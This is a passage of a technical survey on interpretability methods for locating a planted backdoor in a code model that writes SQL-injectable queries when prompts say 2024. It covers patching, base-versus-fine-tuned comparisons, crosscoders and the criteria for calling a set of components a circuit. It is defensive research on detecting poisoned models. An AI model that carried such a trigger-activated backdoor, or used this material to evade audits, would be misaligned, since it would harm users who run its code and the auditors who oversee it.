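where $a_{\text{source}}$ is the saved activity and $a_{\text{dest}}$ is the activity it would replace. Backpropagation, the algorithm that also computes gradients during training, finds the gradient for every component in one pass. Two forward passes and one backward pass therefore give estimates for all components on a prompt pair, according to Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*. The alternative for a 70-billion-parameter model and a prompt of 1,024 tokens would be 2.7 billion patched runs,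 one for each neuron at each position.

The estimate is exact only if $M$ changes linearly between the two runs. Attention often breaks this assumption. When only one position's score $z$ varies, a head's attention weight on that position follows the S-shaped curve $1/(1+e^{-z})$, which is nearly flat at its ends. If $z$ for the year token is 6 in the triggered run and 0 in the clean run, the weight falls from 0.998 to 0.5.

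| Where the gradient is taken | Estimated change in the weight |
| --- | --- |
| Triggered run | −0.015 |
| Midway between the runs | −0.27 |
| Clean run | −1.5 |
| True change | −0.50 |

The estimate from the triggered run would make this head look irrelevant, and the one from the clean run is impossible, since a weight can't fall by more than 1. The midway gradient gives the closest estimate of the three. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) likewise found that midway gradients came close to the measured effects of patching. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) uses a related method that averages the gradients at several points between the runs.

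Kramár and colleagues correct the attention problem by computing the new attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the network. They also found that a component's direct effect on the output and its effect through later layers can nearly cancel, so a small error in either can make the estimate far too small. They reduce this problem by repeating the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer.

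Curvature in the rest of the network causes more general errors. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared estimated and measured effects in 14 combinations of model and task. For the five most important components, the average error ranged from 7% to 69% of the spread of true effects. One attention head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by its measured effect but 27th by its estimate. Adding a second-order term, which accounts for how the gradient changes, raised its estimated rank to 12th. On a name-completion task in Llama-3.1-8B, a five-step version of this correction cut the error from 20% to 3.5%. On factual recall in the same model, the correction only cut the error from 53% to 49%.

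A common remedy is to rank components by their estimates and then patch the highest-ranked ones exactly. This catches overestimates but misses important components with estimates near zero, because they are never checked. Kramár and colleagues therefore also patch random groups of the remaining components to look for large effects. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, use some of the exact patches to correct the other estimates. Because errors on one prompt tend to have the same sign, the researchers measure a small sample of neurons and shift every unmeasured estimate by the sample's median error. In Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with spending the same computing time only on the top-ranked neurons.

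A large, accurate estimate can still be misleading about the backdoor. Antoun and colleagues warn that, for a trigger that switches the output to French, late-layer features can score highly because they help produce French words, even if changing them doesn't control the backdoor. In the running example, features that help write format strings could score highly for the same reason.

### Searching for a circuit automatically

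Algorithms can apply these tests to a whole network. ACDC, one of the best known, works backwards from the output through the connections. It replaces each connection's activity with activity from the other prompt and deletes the connection if the output hardly changes. The remaining connections form the proposed circuit. Edge attribution patching is much faster because it scores all connections with gradients, but errors in the scores carry over into the circuit. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found only a weak correlation between these scores and exact patching ($R^2 = 0.27$). *Failure by Interference* (2025), which studies how code models close brackets, went back to exact patching because the faster method's circuits didn't reproduce the model's behaviour well.

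A circuit that reproduces a model's usual answers can miss much of what the model does. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) reports one test in which an ACDC circuit agreed with the full model on 98.7% of the examples the model got right, but on only 9.3% of those it got wrong. Similarly, a circuit built from prompts where a backdoor works may not explain the model's behavior on prompts where the backdoor fails.

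### Choices that change the result

**Replacement values.** To remove a component's contribution, researchers replace its output with zero, an average, its output from a run with random noise added to the input, or its output on a matched prompt. Zero is the simplest choice, but the component may never normally output zero, and zeroing it removes everything it does. For example, zeroing a head that helps write all database queries would suppress the payload without showing that the head has anything to do with the trigger. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) uses a milder ablation that makes a head attend equally to all earlier positions, so it still passes on information but no longer selects it.

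An average keeps the activity in a more normal range, but the result depends on which prompts are averaged. If half of them contain the trigger, the average still contains half of the trigger's signal. *Backdoor Attribution* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses averages for the sufficiency test instead. It averages each head's activity over triggered prompts, which removes most of what is specific to any one prompt, and inserts the result into clean runs.

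Adding random noise to the input can damage the mechanism being studied. Zhang and Nanda examined GPT-2 heads that complete a sentence by copying the correct one of two names. These heads normally put 58% of their attention on the correct name, but with noise they put 26% on it and 21% on the other name. Restoring the heads that guide them then brought the logit difference back to only 0.49, compared with 1.04 when the altered prompt was an ordinary sentence with a name swapped. In another task, the peak effect of the MLP layers was two to five times as high with noise as with a matched replacement.

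Both pairs of authors recommend matched prompts where possible. The comparison then isolates what differs between the prompts, and all the activity comes from normal text. The saved activity can also come from another model, such as the one before fine-tuning. Even with normal values, a circuit may work only for the replacements tested, so *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) searches for circuits that provably keep working across a range of them.

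**Token positions.** Patching one position at a time requires the two prompts to line up token by token. Changing 2024 to 2023 normally preserves the alignment, but deleting a trigger comment shifts every later token. The experimenter can instead replace the comment with a neutral one that has the same number of tokens in the model's tokenizer. Abdelsalam and colleagues made sure all four of their models split each edited part into the same number of tokens.

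**Output measure.** Probabilities and logit differences can rank components differently. With the earlier logit differences of −2, 1 and 4, and counting only the two tokens, the unsafe token has a probability of 12% in the clean run, 73% in the patched run and 98% in the triggered run. The patch recovers 50% of the logit gap but 71% of the probability gap. Probability can also fail to reveal components that suppress an answer. In one of Zhang and Nanda's experiments, the answer had a probability of 3% before patching, so patching could lower it by at most three percentage points, and this measure did not detect a head known to suppress the answer. A head that suppresses the payload could be missed in the same way.

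Both papers prefer the logit difference, but a patch that breaks the model may also change this metric by pushing both logits towards the same value. In the running example, moving $M$ from −2 to 0 in this way would count as 33% recovery, although the patch carried no information about the year. *Test, then Route* (2026) guards against this by counting a changed answer only if the two candidate answers still have a combined probability of at least 30%.

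### Scoring a payload that is a piece of code

A single logit difference can't fully measure a payload as long and variable as an injectable query. There are three main ways to score such a payload.

| Score | Cost per patch and prompt | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First token where safe and unsafe code differ | One run | Other forms of the payload |
| Likelihood of a complete, fixed payload | One run | Payloads with different wording |
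| Static analysis of generated code | One step per generated token, plus the analysis | Small effects, and flaws that the analyser doesn't recognise |

The experimenter gives the model the code up to the first token where the safe and unsafe versions differ, and compares the logits there. Abdelsalam and colleagues did this for unit tests, ending the prompt at `assert compute(4) ==` and comparing the two possible values after it. This gives a continuous score that suits a search over thousands of components.

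It is hard to choose the point at which to test. Some of Kumar's queries differ only after the closing quotation mark, so a test at the opening one is too early for them, while a test after the `f` of a format string is too late.

**The likelihood of a fixed payload.** Yu and colleagues score the whole payload $y$, given prompt $x$, by its length-normalised probability:

$$s(y\mid x) = P(y\mid x)^{1/|y|} = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{|y|} P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)^{1/|y|}$$

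This score is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so a long payload doesn't score lower just for being long. A head's effect is the score with the patch minus the score without it. Because the payload is already known, the model can process all its tokens in one run instead of generating them in $|y|$ steps.

Averaging over tokens dilutes the effect of a trigger that changes only one of them. Suppose a payload has 30 tokens, and the trigger raises the probability of one from 1% to 90% while the others stay at 90%. The payload becomes 90 times as likely, but the averaged score rises only from 0.77 to 0.90. A patch that raised the other 29 tokens to 98% each would produce about half of that rise without affecting the choice between safe and unsafe code.

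Comparing the payload with a safe version of the same query removes much of this problem, because both contain the same table and column names. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), a study of models that read values from charts, makes this kind of comparison by using the difference between the total log-probabilities of two complete answers as $M$ in the recovery formula. With code, this difference still measures only the preference between two particular programs. If a patch makes the model switch from one injectable form to another, the score falls even though the output is just as unsafe.

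**Generated code.** Of the three methods, only letting the patched model write its own answer measures the attack success rate directly, but it is too slow for a broad search. Testing 784 heads on 100 prompts with 60-token answers would take about 4.7 million generation steps, compared with 78,400 runs for either of the other scores. It also gives only a yes or no for each program, so removing a head that lowers the attack success rate from 100% to 95% would change the result for about one program in 20. Heimersheim and Nanda consider such all-or-nothing measures better for confirming a result than for exploring.

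The experimenter must also decide whether to keep the patch in place during generation. If the patch applies only at the last prompt token, attention heads at later positions can still copy the year directly from the date, and the payload may reappear after a few tokens.

A narrow definition of the payload can make a failed repair look successful. *why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor* repeats experiments by Yu and colleagues in which the payload is a fixed sentence refusing to help. After ablation of 32 heads in Llama-2-7B, the exact sentence appeared on only 65% of triggered prompts, but the model still refused about 99% of the time, often with slightly different wording. Counting only the exact sentence was also misleading when the intervention was to subtract a backdoor direction from the residual stream. Layer 20 looked best by that count, but subtracting the direction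 at layer 11 gave about ten times as many good answers.

A static analyser that recognises only four forms of injectable query would miss a fifth. It may also report no vulnerability in a program that doesn't run or contains no query. The experimenter should therefore count safe working programs separately from broken ones, and repeat the count on clean prompts to see whether the patch has made the model worse at ordinary coding.

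## Comparing the fine-tuned model with its base

Patching between a 2023 prompt and a 2024 prompt finds the components that carry the year to the payload, including components that the model had before anyone planted a backdoor. An investigator who has the base checkpoint (the weights saved before fine-tuning) can identify which components fine-tuning changed. Both models can run on the same prompt, so any difference between them isn't due to the prompt. The investigator can copy activations from one model into the other, restore some of the base weights, or train a sparse dictionary on activations from both models.

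### Moving activations between the models

Let $a_S^{\text{ft}}(x)$ be the activity of a set of components $S$ when the fine-tuned model processes prompt $x$. The investigator patches these values into the base model's run on the same prompt. With $M$ as the output score, recovery is now a share of the gap between the two models:

$$R(S)=\frac{M\big(f_{\text{base}}(x);\,a_S\leftarrow a_S^{\text{ft}}(x)\big)-M\big(f_{\text{base}}(x)\big)}{M\big(f_{\text{ft}}(x)\big)-M\big(f_{\text{base}}(x)\big)}$$

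This is the sufficiency test. The necessity test copies base activity into the fine-tuned model.

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, introduced this swap of activations between models to study how Llama-7B tracks which of seven boxes holds each object. They found a circuit of 72 attention heads that matched the full model's 66% accuracy. Goat-7B, a version of Llama-7B fine-tuned on arithmetic, reached 82% on the same task, and the same 72 heads alone reached 73% in that model. Goat-7B's own circuit had 175 heads, including nearly all of the original 72. When the researchers copied the activations of the heads that fetch the answer from Goat-7B into Llama-7B, the base model performed as well as the fine-tuned one, showing that fine-tuning had strengthened an existing circuit.

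A backdoor might likewise reuse attention heads that already moved information about years between tokens. The analogy is loose, though, because box tracking improved as a side effect of training on something else, while training on poisoned data directly reinforces a new link between a year and a way of writing queries.

*Specialist Mediators* (Asiaee, 2026) applied the swap to whole models. It fine-tuned all the weights of Pythia-410M on 1,024 examples from one of three question sets, then copied activations from the fine-tuned model's 384 attention heads and 24 MLPs into the base. The score was the average log-probability per token of the reference answer, including the end-of-text token. The table gives the gain from fine-tuning in nats (natural-log units) and the share of that gain that the highest-ranked components recovered.

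| Question set | Gain (nats) | Top 5 components | Top 16 components | Share of gain from the end token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| School mathematics | 1.21 | 34% | 69% | 6% |
| Multiple choice, many subjects | 3.82 | 93% | 98% | 89% |
| Biomedical yes/no/maybe | 8.38 | 103% | 102% | 62% |

Most of the gain in the last two rows, which five components seem to explain almost entirely, came from learning to stop after a short answer. The multiple-choice model was still at chance accuracy, and the biomedical model answered "yes" to 99.7% of the test questions. In mathematics, where the end token hardly mattered, five components recovered only a third of the gain. An experiment that scores the likelihood of a complete payload could mislead in the same way, because fine-tuning on short database functions also teaches a model how such functions usually look and where they end.

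The size of a change in activity is a poor guide to its importance. In a larger model, Pythia-1.4B, the five components that ranked highest by patching recovered 94% of the biomedical gain. Copying the five components whose activity had changed most lowered the base model's performance by an amount equal to 71% of that gain.

### Swapping what the model stored about the prompt

For each token, an attention head computes a key and a value. At a later position $t$, the head compares its query $q_t$ with the earlier keys and adds up the values according to how well they match:

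$$o_t=\sum_{i\le t}\alpha_{ti}\,v_i,\qquad \alpha_{ti}=\frac{\exp(q_t\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j\le t}\exp(q_t\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}$$

Here $d$ is the length of a key. Software stores the keys and values in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them for every new token. In a standard transformer, earlier positions can influence later ones only through these keys and values. Replacing $k_i$ and $v_i$ for the prompt with those from the other model therefore shows whether a fine-tuned behaviour arises while the model processes the prompt or while it generates the answer.

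Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, used LoRA to fine-tune Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.1-8B on twelve tasks, then swapped key-value caches between the base and fine-tuned models in both directions. They swapped the cache for all prompt tokens but the last, for the whole prompt, or for the prompt and the answer so far. Habits such as always answering in German mostly moved with the cache. The base model adopted them when it used the fine-tuned model's cache, and the fine-tuned model mostly lost them when it used the base's. Harmful attitudes learned from bad medical advice also moved, though less completely. With the whole cache swapped, Qwen2.5-7B gave misaligned answers 4.8% of the time, compared with 7.2% for the fine-tuned model and none for the base. Skills such as extracting records in a fixed format mostly stayed with the fine-tuned weights.

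The effect was concentrated at a few positions, mainly in the system prompt (the standing instructions before the user's message), the chat template's markers and the last prompt token. These tokens were identical in every training example, whereas a trigger year must vary between examples to turn the payload on or off. None of the twelve tasks had a trigger, so we don't know whether a year-dependent payload would behave like a habit or like a skill.

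The learning rate also matters. At the default of $10^{-5}$, the German habit disappeared when the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B used the base's cache for all prompt tokens but the last. It persisted in 64% of answers at $10^{-4}$ and 86% at $2\times10^{-4}$. Kumar trained the LoRA version of the 2023/2024 model at $3\times10^{-4}$. If the pattern holds for that model, which is much smaller, much of the backdoor would still work with the base's cache, even if giving the base the fine-tuned model's cache was enough to make it produce the payload.

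### Putting back the old weights

An activation patch replaces everything that reaches a component, along with the component's own work. Restoring weights avoids this. The component receives the same input as before but processes it as the base model would. For LoRA, the investigator multiplies each added matrix by a switch $\gamma_c$:

$$W_c(\gamma)=W_c+\gamma_c B_cA_c,\qquad \gamma_c\in\{0,1\}$$

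Setting $\gamma_c$ to 0 restores matrix $c$ exactly. After full fine-tuning, the same formula works with $W_c^{\text{ft}}-W_c$ in place of $B_cA_c$. Kumar's LoRA model has seven such matrices in each of 32 layers, so testing each one alone takes 224 settings. Testing every combination is impossible, and testing matrices one at a time misses those that can perform the same function as one another. Each attention matrix contains the weights for all the heads in its layer, so testing a single head requires restoring only that head's part of the matrix.

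The switch can also depend on the token position. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* (Nief, Reber and colleagues, 2025) used this to find where models retrieve facts learned in fine-tuning, such as which actors starred together in an invented film. Using the fine-tuned weights only at the first actor's name and at the last token before the answer nearly matched the accuracy of the fully fine-tuned model. Using them everywhere except those two positions brought accuracy close to zero. In some models and sentences, one of the two positions was enough. In the running example, if fine-tuned weights at the year token alone were enough to produce the payload, that would mean fine-tuning had changed how the model encodes the year. If they were needed only where the query begins, fine-tuning would have changed how the model uses a year that it could already encode.

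Swapping prompts, swapping activations and swapping weights can each find parts of the backdoor circuit that the other two miss. The table is for a test on a 2024 prompt, assuming there are no backup components.

| Part of the backdoored model | Swap 2023 and 2024 activity | Swap activity between models | Restore base weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Changed by fine-tuning; turns 2024 into a preference for format strings | Found | Found | Found |
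| Unchanged; passes on a signal that fine-tuning created | Found | Found | Missed |
| Unchanged; carries the year just as it did in the base | Found | Missed | Missed |
| Changed; makes format strings likelier in any year | Missed | Found | Found |

A complete account of the backdoor must include the first three rows, including the parts that fine-tuning did not change. Repeating the model comparisons on 2023 prompts distinguishes the first row from the last, because a general preference for format strings also affects those prompts.

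An engineer can't tell which weights to edit just by finding important activity. Asiaee trained small LoRA adapters on the layers that patching had ranked highest. On mathematics, they ended with a higher loss than adapters of the same size on random layers (1.310 compared with 1.278). On the other two question sets, they did slightly better than the adapters on random layers, but the difference was smaller than the variation between training runs.

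### Learning features of what changed

Swaps need a list of components to test. A difference SAE instead learns directions from the change in activity itself. For a prompt that both models process, let $\Delta a=a^{\text{ft}}-a^{\text{base}}$ at one layer and token. In Kumar's version, the autoencoder computes

$$z=\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\Delta a+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \widehat{\Delta a}=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

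and training minimises $\|\Delta a-\widehat{\Delta a}\|^2+\lambda\|z\|_1$. ReLU sets negative values to zero, and the last term is an L1 penalty. Anything the two models do identically cancels out, so the dictionary has room for small changes. The subtraction also discards information, because a feature that rose from 0 to 3 looks the same as one that rose from 2 to 5.

A crosscoder keeps both sets of activity. Each feature $j$ has one strength $z_j$ for a given input but a separate direction in each model:

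$$\hat a^{\text{base}}=\sum_j z_j d_j^{\text{base}}+b^{\text{base}},\qquad \hat a^{\text{ft}}=\sum_j z_j d_j^{\text{ft}}+b^{\text{ft}}$$

If $d_j^{\text{base}}$ has a norm near zero and $d_j^{\text{ft}}$ does not, feature $j$ appears to exist only in the fine-tuned model. An investigator could examine such features first.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that many such features are false. The usual training penalty, $\lambda\sum_j z_j(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\|+\|d_j^{\text{ft}}\|)$, causes two errors, one of which is shrinkage. If a feature contributes $c$ to a model's activity and overlaps with no other feature, minimising $(c-u)^2+\lambda u$ gives a reconstructed contribution of $u=\max(0,\,c-\lambda/2)$. With $\lambda=0.4$, a contribution of 1 in the fine-tuned model becomes 0.8, while a contribution of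 0.15 in the base becomes 0, so the feature wrongly appears to be absent from the base.

The other error is splitting a shared feature into two, one with only the base direction and one with only the fine-tuned direction. The sparsity penalty on the shared feature is $z_j(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\|+\|d_j^{\text{ft}}\|)$, and the two separate features have the same total penalty, so training doesn't favor the shared one. Minder and colleagues found pairs of supposedly model-specific features that pointed in exactly the same direction.

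"Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning" compares the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. An L1 crosscoder labeled 3,176 features as chat-only, but for most of them, the chat direction also helped explain the base model's activations, so they were not truly chat-only. The L1 penalty can shrink a feature's base direction to zero even when the base model uses that feature, and the crosscoder can split a shared concept into separate base and chat features. A BatchTopK crosscoder largely avoids both errors. It has no penalty on the length of a direction, and it keeps only the strongest features in each batch, so splitting a concept uses up two places instead of one.

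The researchers then took the features that each crosscoder ranked as most chat-specific, added them to the base model's activations and passed the result through the chat model's later layers. With BatchTopK, the top half of the features closed 50% of the gap between the two models' predictions near the start of the answer, and the bottom half closed 6%. With L1, the top half did no better than the bottom half. Even using all the features closed only 59% of the gap over whole answers, so failing to find a backdoor feature is weak evidence that there isn't one.

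BatchTopK can still miss a backdoor, because a change that appears on few inputs contributes little to the total error. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, reserve 80% of the dictionary for differences and add the loss

$$\mathcal L_\Delta=\big\|\Delta a-(W_{\text{ft}}-W_{\text{base}})z_\Delta\big\|^2$$

where $z_\Delta$ contains only the reserved features and the two matrices hold the features' directions in each model. They tested ten models with narrowly trained behaviours, such as a false belief about baking or a habit of giving risky financial advice. Their method found a feature that controlled or clearly matched the behaviour in all ten. A BatchTopK crosscoder with 400 active features did so in four. None of the ten had a trigger. Kumar's comparison on the SQL-injection backdoor favoured the difference SAE, but the only crosscoder in it used an L1 penalty.

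Neither kind of dictionary can distinguish a new concept from an old one that is now activated by a new trigger. If the base model already had a feature for format strings and fine-tuning made it respond to 2024, a crosscoder may produce a feature that appears to exist only in the fine-tuned model.

### Whether a swap means anything

All the swaps assume that a given activation value plays the same role in both models. A shared architecture doesn't guarantee this. If the neurons in one model's MLP were reordered along with their weights, its output wouldn't change, but copying neuron 5's value into neuron 5 of the other model would be meaningless. Fine-tuning starts from the base's weights, so such a mismatch is unlikely after light training. The success of Prakash and colleagues' swaps supports the assumption for their models.

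Asiaee's swap of all 408 components recovered between 99.7% and 101.3% of the gain, but it replaced nearly the whole computation, so it tested little more than whether the fine-tuned layers still fitted the base's input and output vectors. Smaller swaps test the assumption more strictly because they mix the two models' activity. On mathematics, copying only the 24 MLPs made the base worse by 1.6 times the gain, although copying the MLPs and attention heads together recovered all of the gain.

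Heavy fine-tuning can break the match between the two models' activity. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) replaced fine-tuned activity with base activity along one direction at a time. In Gemma 3 1B, replacing even directions unrelated to the training subject disrupted the model's predictions, probably because its activity had moved so far from the base's. Swapping unrelated directions is a useful control for a backdoor experiment. Another is swapping activity on ordinary prompts that both models answer alike, which should leave the output unchanged. As with patching between prompts, broken output should be counted separately. Loos and Eberle's cache swaps usually left answers coherent, but on one parsing task 17% to 41% of answers became endless repetition.

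Crosscoders depend less on the two models having matching coordinates, because they learn separate directions for each model. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, which differ in design and training. A difference SAE needs matching coordinates because it subtracts one model's activations from the other's.

### The missing clean twin

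A valid swap between a backdoored model and its base also measures the effects of ordinary fine-tuning. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* shows that these effects appear even on unrelated web text. The researchers recorded the average change in activations over the first five tokens and gave another language model the information they could extract from it. After asking the models a few questions, it identified the broad training subject of 30 of 33 fine-tuned models. A code model trained on database functions would probably show such a change whether or not its training data were poisoned. Mixing in unrelated text during training greatly reduced the effect, so experiments on models trained only on database functions may make a backdoor look easier to find than it would be in a broadly trained code model.

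A better comparison is a clean twin, which starts from the same base and trains with the same settings on the same data, without the backdoor. For Kumar's model, one could replace the 2,000 injectable answers with safe ones. Shuffling the years among the 5,000 examples would be a stricter control. That twin would see just as much insecure code, but the year would no longer predict it. The effect specific to the backdoor is then

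$$D=\big[M_{\text{bd}}(x_{2024})-M_{\text{bd}}(x_{2023})\big]-\big[M_{\text{twin}}(x_{2024})-M_{\text{twin}}(x_{2023})\big]$$

where $M_{\text{bd}}$ and $M_{\text{twin}}$ are the output scores of the backdoored model and its twin. General changes in coding style cancel out within each bracket, and any ordinary response to the year cancels between the brackets.

Comparing a backdoored model with a single twin may not be enough, because differences between them could come from the random seed or the sample used in fine-tuning. When Asiaee repeated the multiple-choice fine-tuning with different seeds and samples, the lists of the eight most important components overlapped by only 0.21 on average, where 1 means identical lists.

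Researchers who plant their own backdoors can train clean twins of their models, using the same data without the poisoned examples. An auditor who downloads a suspicious model usually cannot, because they have neither its training data nor a list of the poisoned examples. The auditor can instead fine-tune the public base on similar code from a trusted source, but any difference between the two models could then come from the datasets rather than a backdoor.

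## What it takes to show that a set of components is the backdoor's circuit

Patching between prompts or between models identifies components that affect the payload. Calling them "the backdoor's circuit" involves at least six claims. One claim can be true of a set of components while another is false, as the invented cases below show.

| Claim about the set | Test | A set that fails | What that set passes |
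| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It detects the trigger | Its activity differs between 2024 and 2023 prompts | A head that helps write every query, whatever the year | Necessity: zeroing it stops the payload |
| It is necessary | Removing it stops the payload | A neuron that responds to 2024 but only affects date comments | Detection |
| It is sufficient | Its triggered activity causes the payload in a clean run | The year head, when the payload needs both a year and a project name | Necessity |
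| It is complete | No other component can do the same job | One of two heads that both carry the year | Sufficiency |
| It is minimal | Every member contributes | The right heads plus fifty idle neurons | Sufficiency |
| It is specific | Normal coding survives its removal | All the neurons that help write format strings | Necessity |

*A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) lists three standard criteria for a circuit: faithfulness, completeness and minimality. Let $G$ be the whole network and $S$ the proposed circuit. Let $m(S)$ be the average output score on triggered prompts when only $S$ keeps its normal activity and everything else receives replacement values. Faithfulness is then

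$$F(S)=\frac{m(S)-m(\varnothing)}{m(G)-m(\varnothing)}$$

A complete circuit $S$ also behaves like the full model $G$ when the same components are removed from both, so $m(S\setminus K)\approx m(G\setminus K)$ for every subset $K$ of $S$. If heads A and B both carry the year, the set {A} is faithful but incomplete, because knocking out A stops the payload in the circuit but not in the full model. Twenty heads have about a million subsets, so *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) uses a simpler check that removes the whole circuit and measures how much of the behaviour remains. Specificity is not among the standard criteria, probably because most circuit research aims to explain a behaviour rather than remove it.

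Researchers often can't find a minimal circuit. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) found none. A set of 79 heads kept about 60% of the model's preference for the right answer, and a set of 189 did better than the intact model, while a random set failed. Circuit size also depends on how the model was trained. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) trained existing models to use far fewer attention links at almost the same loss. Circuits for the same tasks then needed up to four times fewer heads and up to 100 times fewer connections.

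### A combined procedure

The methods from the earlier sections can test all six claims if the investigator applies them in this order:

1. Write matched 2023 and 2024 prompts, add near-miss triggers such as 2025, and reserve some prompts for the final tests.
2. Nominate units with sparse probes and, separately, with an attribution pass over every unit.
3. Patch the nominated units exactly, in both directions, and keep those with an effect.
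4. Give the whole set its 2023 activity on reserved 2024 prompts, let the model write complete programs, and measure the attack success rate.
5. Steer the model on clean prompts by adding the set's average difference between 2024 and 2023 activity, and count injectable queries.
6. Repeat the ablation and the steering with random sets of the same size from the same layers.
7. Run ordinary coding tasks with the set ablated, including tasks that use dates and format strings.

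A probe alone is a poor way to nominate units because it ranks them by how well they separate clean prompts from triggered ones, which can be unrelated to their effect on the output. Suppose neuron A has an activity of 0 on clean prompts and 5 on triggered ones, and raising its activity by 1 adds 0.01 to the output score $M$. Neuron B averages 1.0 on clean prompts and 1.5 on triggered ones, with a standard deviation of 1, and raising its activity by 1 adds 4 to $M$. A separates the prompts perfectly, while B alone classifies only about 60% of them correctly, so a probe with k = 1 would select A and discard B. But swapping A's activity between clean and triggered prompts changes $M$ by only 0.05, while swapping B's changes it by 2 on average.

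An attribution pass would rank B first because it accounts for each unit's effect on the output. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) used such a pass to shortlist 300 neurons, measured their effects exactly, then kept the six with the largest measured effects and the next six by estimated effect. Including the second six can catch neurons that do little alone but have an effect in combination. The probe is still useful for finding what a unit responds to, which the unit's effect on the payload doesn't reveal.

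The random sets' baseline score may not be zero. *Query Circuits* (2025) reports that random circuits had faithfulness scores of 0.1 to 0.2 on two multiple-choice benchmarks. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) turns the comparison into a statistical test. A candidate set that is no better than a random draw has a 1% chance of beating every one of 99 random sets.

The coding check needs many tasks. With 200 tasks and a pass rate of 80%, the standard error is 2.8 percentage points, so a single run couldn't reliably reveal a loss of three points. Comparing the same tasks before and after ablation makes the check more sensitive.

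### The argument from two results to a circuit

Many claims to have found a circuit rest on two results: a probe can decode the trigger from the set's activity, and patching the set changes the payload. Both can be true of a set that isn't the circuit. The conclusion also needs these premises:

- The patch works because it changes information about the trigger.
- It acts through a path that the model uses in normal runs.
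- Nothing outside the set can do the same job.
- The result doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice of ablation.
- No very different set passes the same tests.

Yavuz gives a counterexample to the premise about trigger information. Zeroing 12 selected neurons in Qwen3-0.6B lowered its preference for the right answer to questions about capital cities by 27%, while zeroing random neurons did almost nothing. The effect carried over to new questions. But replacing the neurons' values with their values from other capital questions changed almost nothing, because their activity was nearly the same on every question. The model depended on a constant signal that had no detectable connection to any particular city. Comparison with random sets can't reveal this kind of dependence, so the procedure above uses 2023 activity instead of zeros.

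Matched replacements don't fully remove the problem. In another experiment, Yavuz asked models about the enemy of the main character in *The Lion King*. Patching 12 neurons with activity from a question about the main character made them answer "Simba" instead of "Scar". Across a set of similar questions, activity from an unrelated question also cut the preference for the right answer by 85% to 92%, so much of the effect was disruption. An investigator studying a backdoor should therefore also patch in activity from unrelated clean prompts. If that suppresses the payload just as well, the experiment hasn't shown that the set carries the year.

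### Patches that open a dormant path

Some methods search for a direction in a component's activity and patch only the part of the activity along it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can work through a path that the model doesn't normally use. Their smallest example is a network with three hidden units. For an input $x$, the units have the values $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is

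$$y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3 = x$$

The signal passes through $h_3$. The unit $h_1$ varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, and $h_2$ could affect the output but is always 0. If we patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along the direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$, the difference between the two runs is $(4, 0, 4)$, and its part along that direction is $(2, 2, 0)$. The patched units are therefore $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output is $2\cdot 2+1=5$. The patch fully reproduces the output for an input of 5 without changing $h_3$, because it uses the variation in $h_1$ to make $h_2$ nonzero.

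A similar case occurs in GPT-2 on the name-completion task. Patching one whole MLP layer moved the logit difference 8% the wrong way, but patching a single learned direction within that layer moved it 46.7% the right way. Removing the part of the direction that the layer's output weights map to zero reduced the effect to 13.5%. Under the same test, the effect of a direction in the residual stream fell only from 140.7% to 127.5%.

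Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that this test also rejects the correct answer. In the three-unit network, patching $h_3$ alone changes the output from 1 to 5. After the part that the output weights ignore is removed, the same patch gives an output of only 1.8, so $h_3$ would count as an illusion too. They also note that the MLP direction changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, and they interpret this as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a partial shift still matters when several components contribute to an answer.

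The reply shows that the test is not conclusive on its own, but the result for the whole layer is harder to dismiss. *Whose Effect Is It?* proves that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts of a state add up to the effect of the whole, so in the GPT-2 example the rest of the layer's activity must have an effect of about −55%. In normal runs, this activity cancels the learned direction's effect, so the direction's large effect doesn't show that the model relies on that layer. The same work found that a common training objective, which rewards a larger effect, selects directions whose effects exceed that of the whole-state patch at most sites inside the network. Changing only the objective removed most of the excess.

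To test for a backdoor, the investigator should compare any direction found within a component with the whole component. A search that rewards code vulnerable to injection may well find a direction that produces it even in an ordinary code model, so the investigator should also run the same search on the base model or a clean twin.

### Components that compensate

Backup heads and other later components can also compensate for an ablation and hide its effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found this in models of many sizes and families. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) warns that ranking components by ablation effect therefore doesn't fully reflect how the intact network works.

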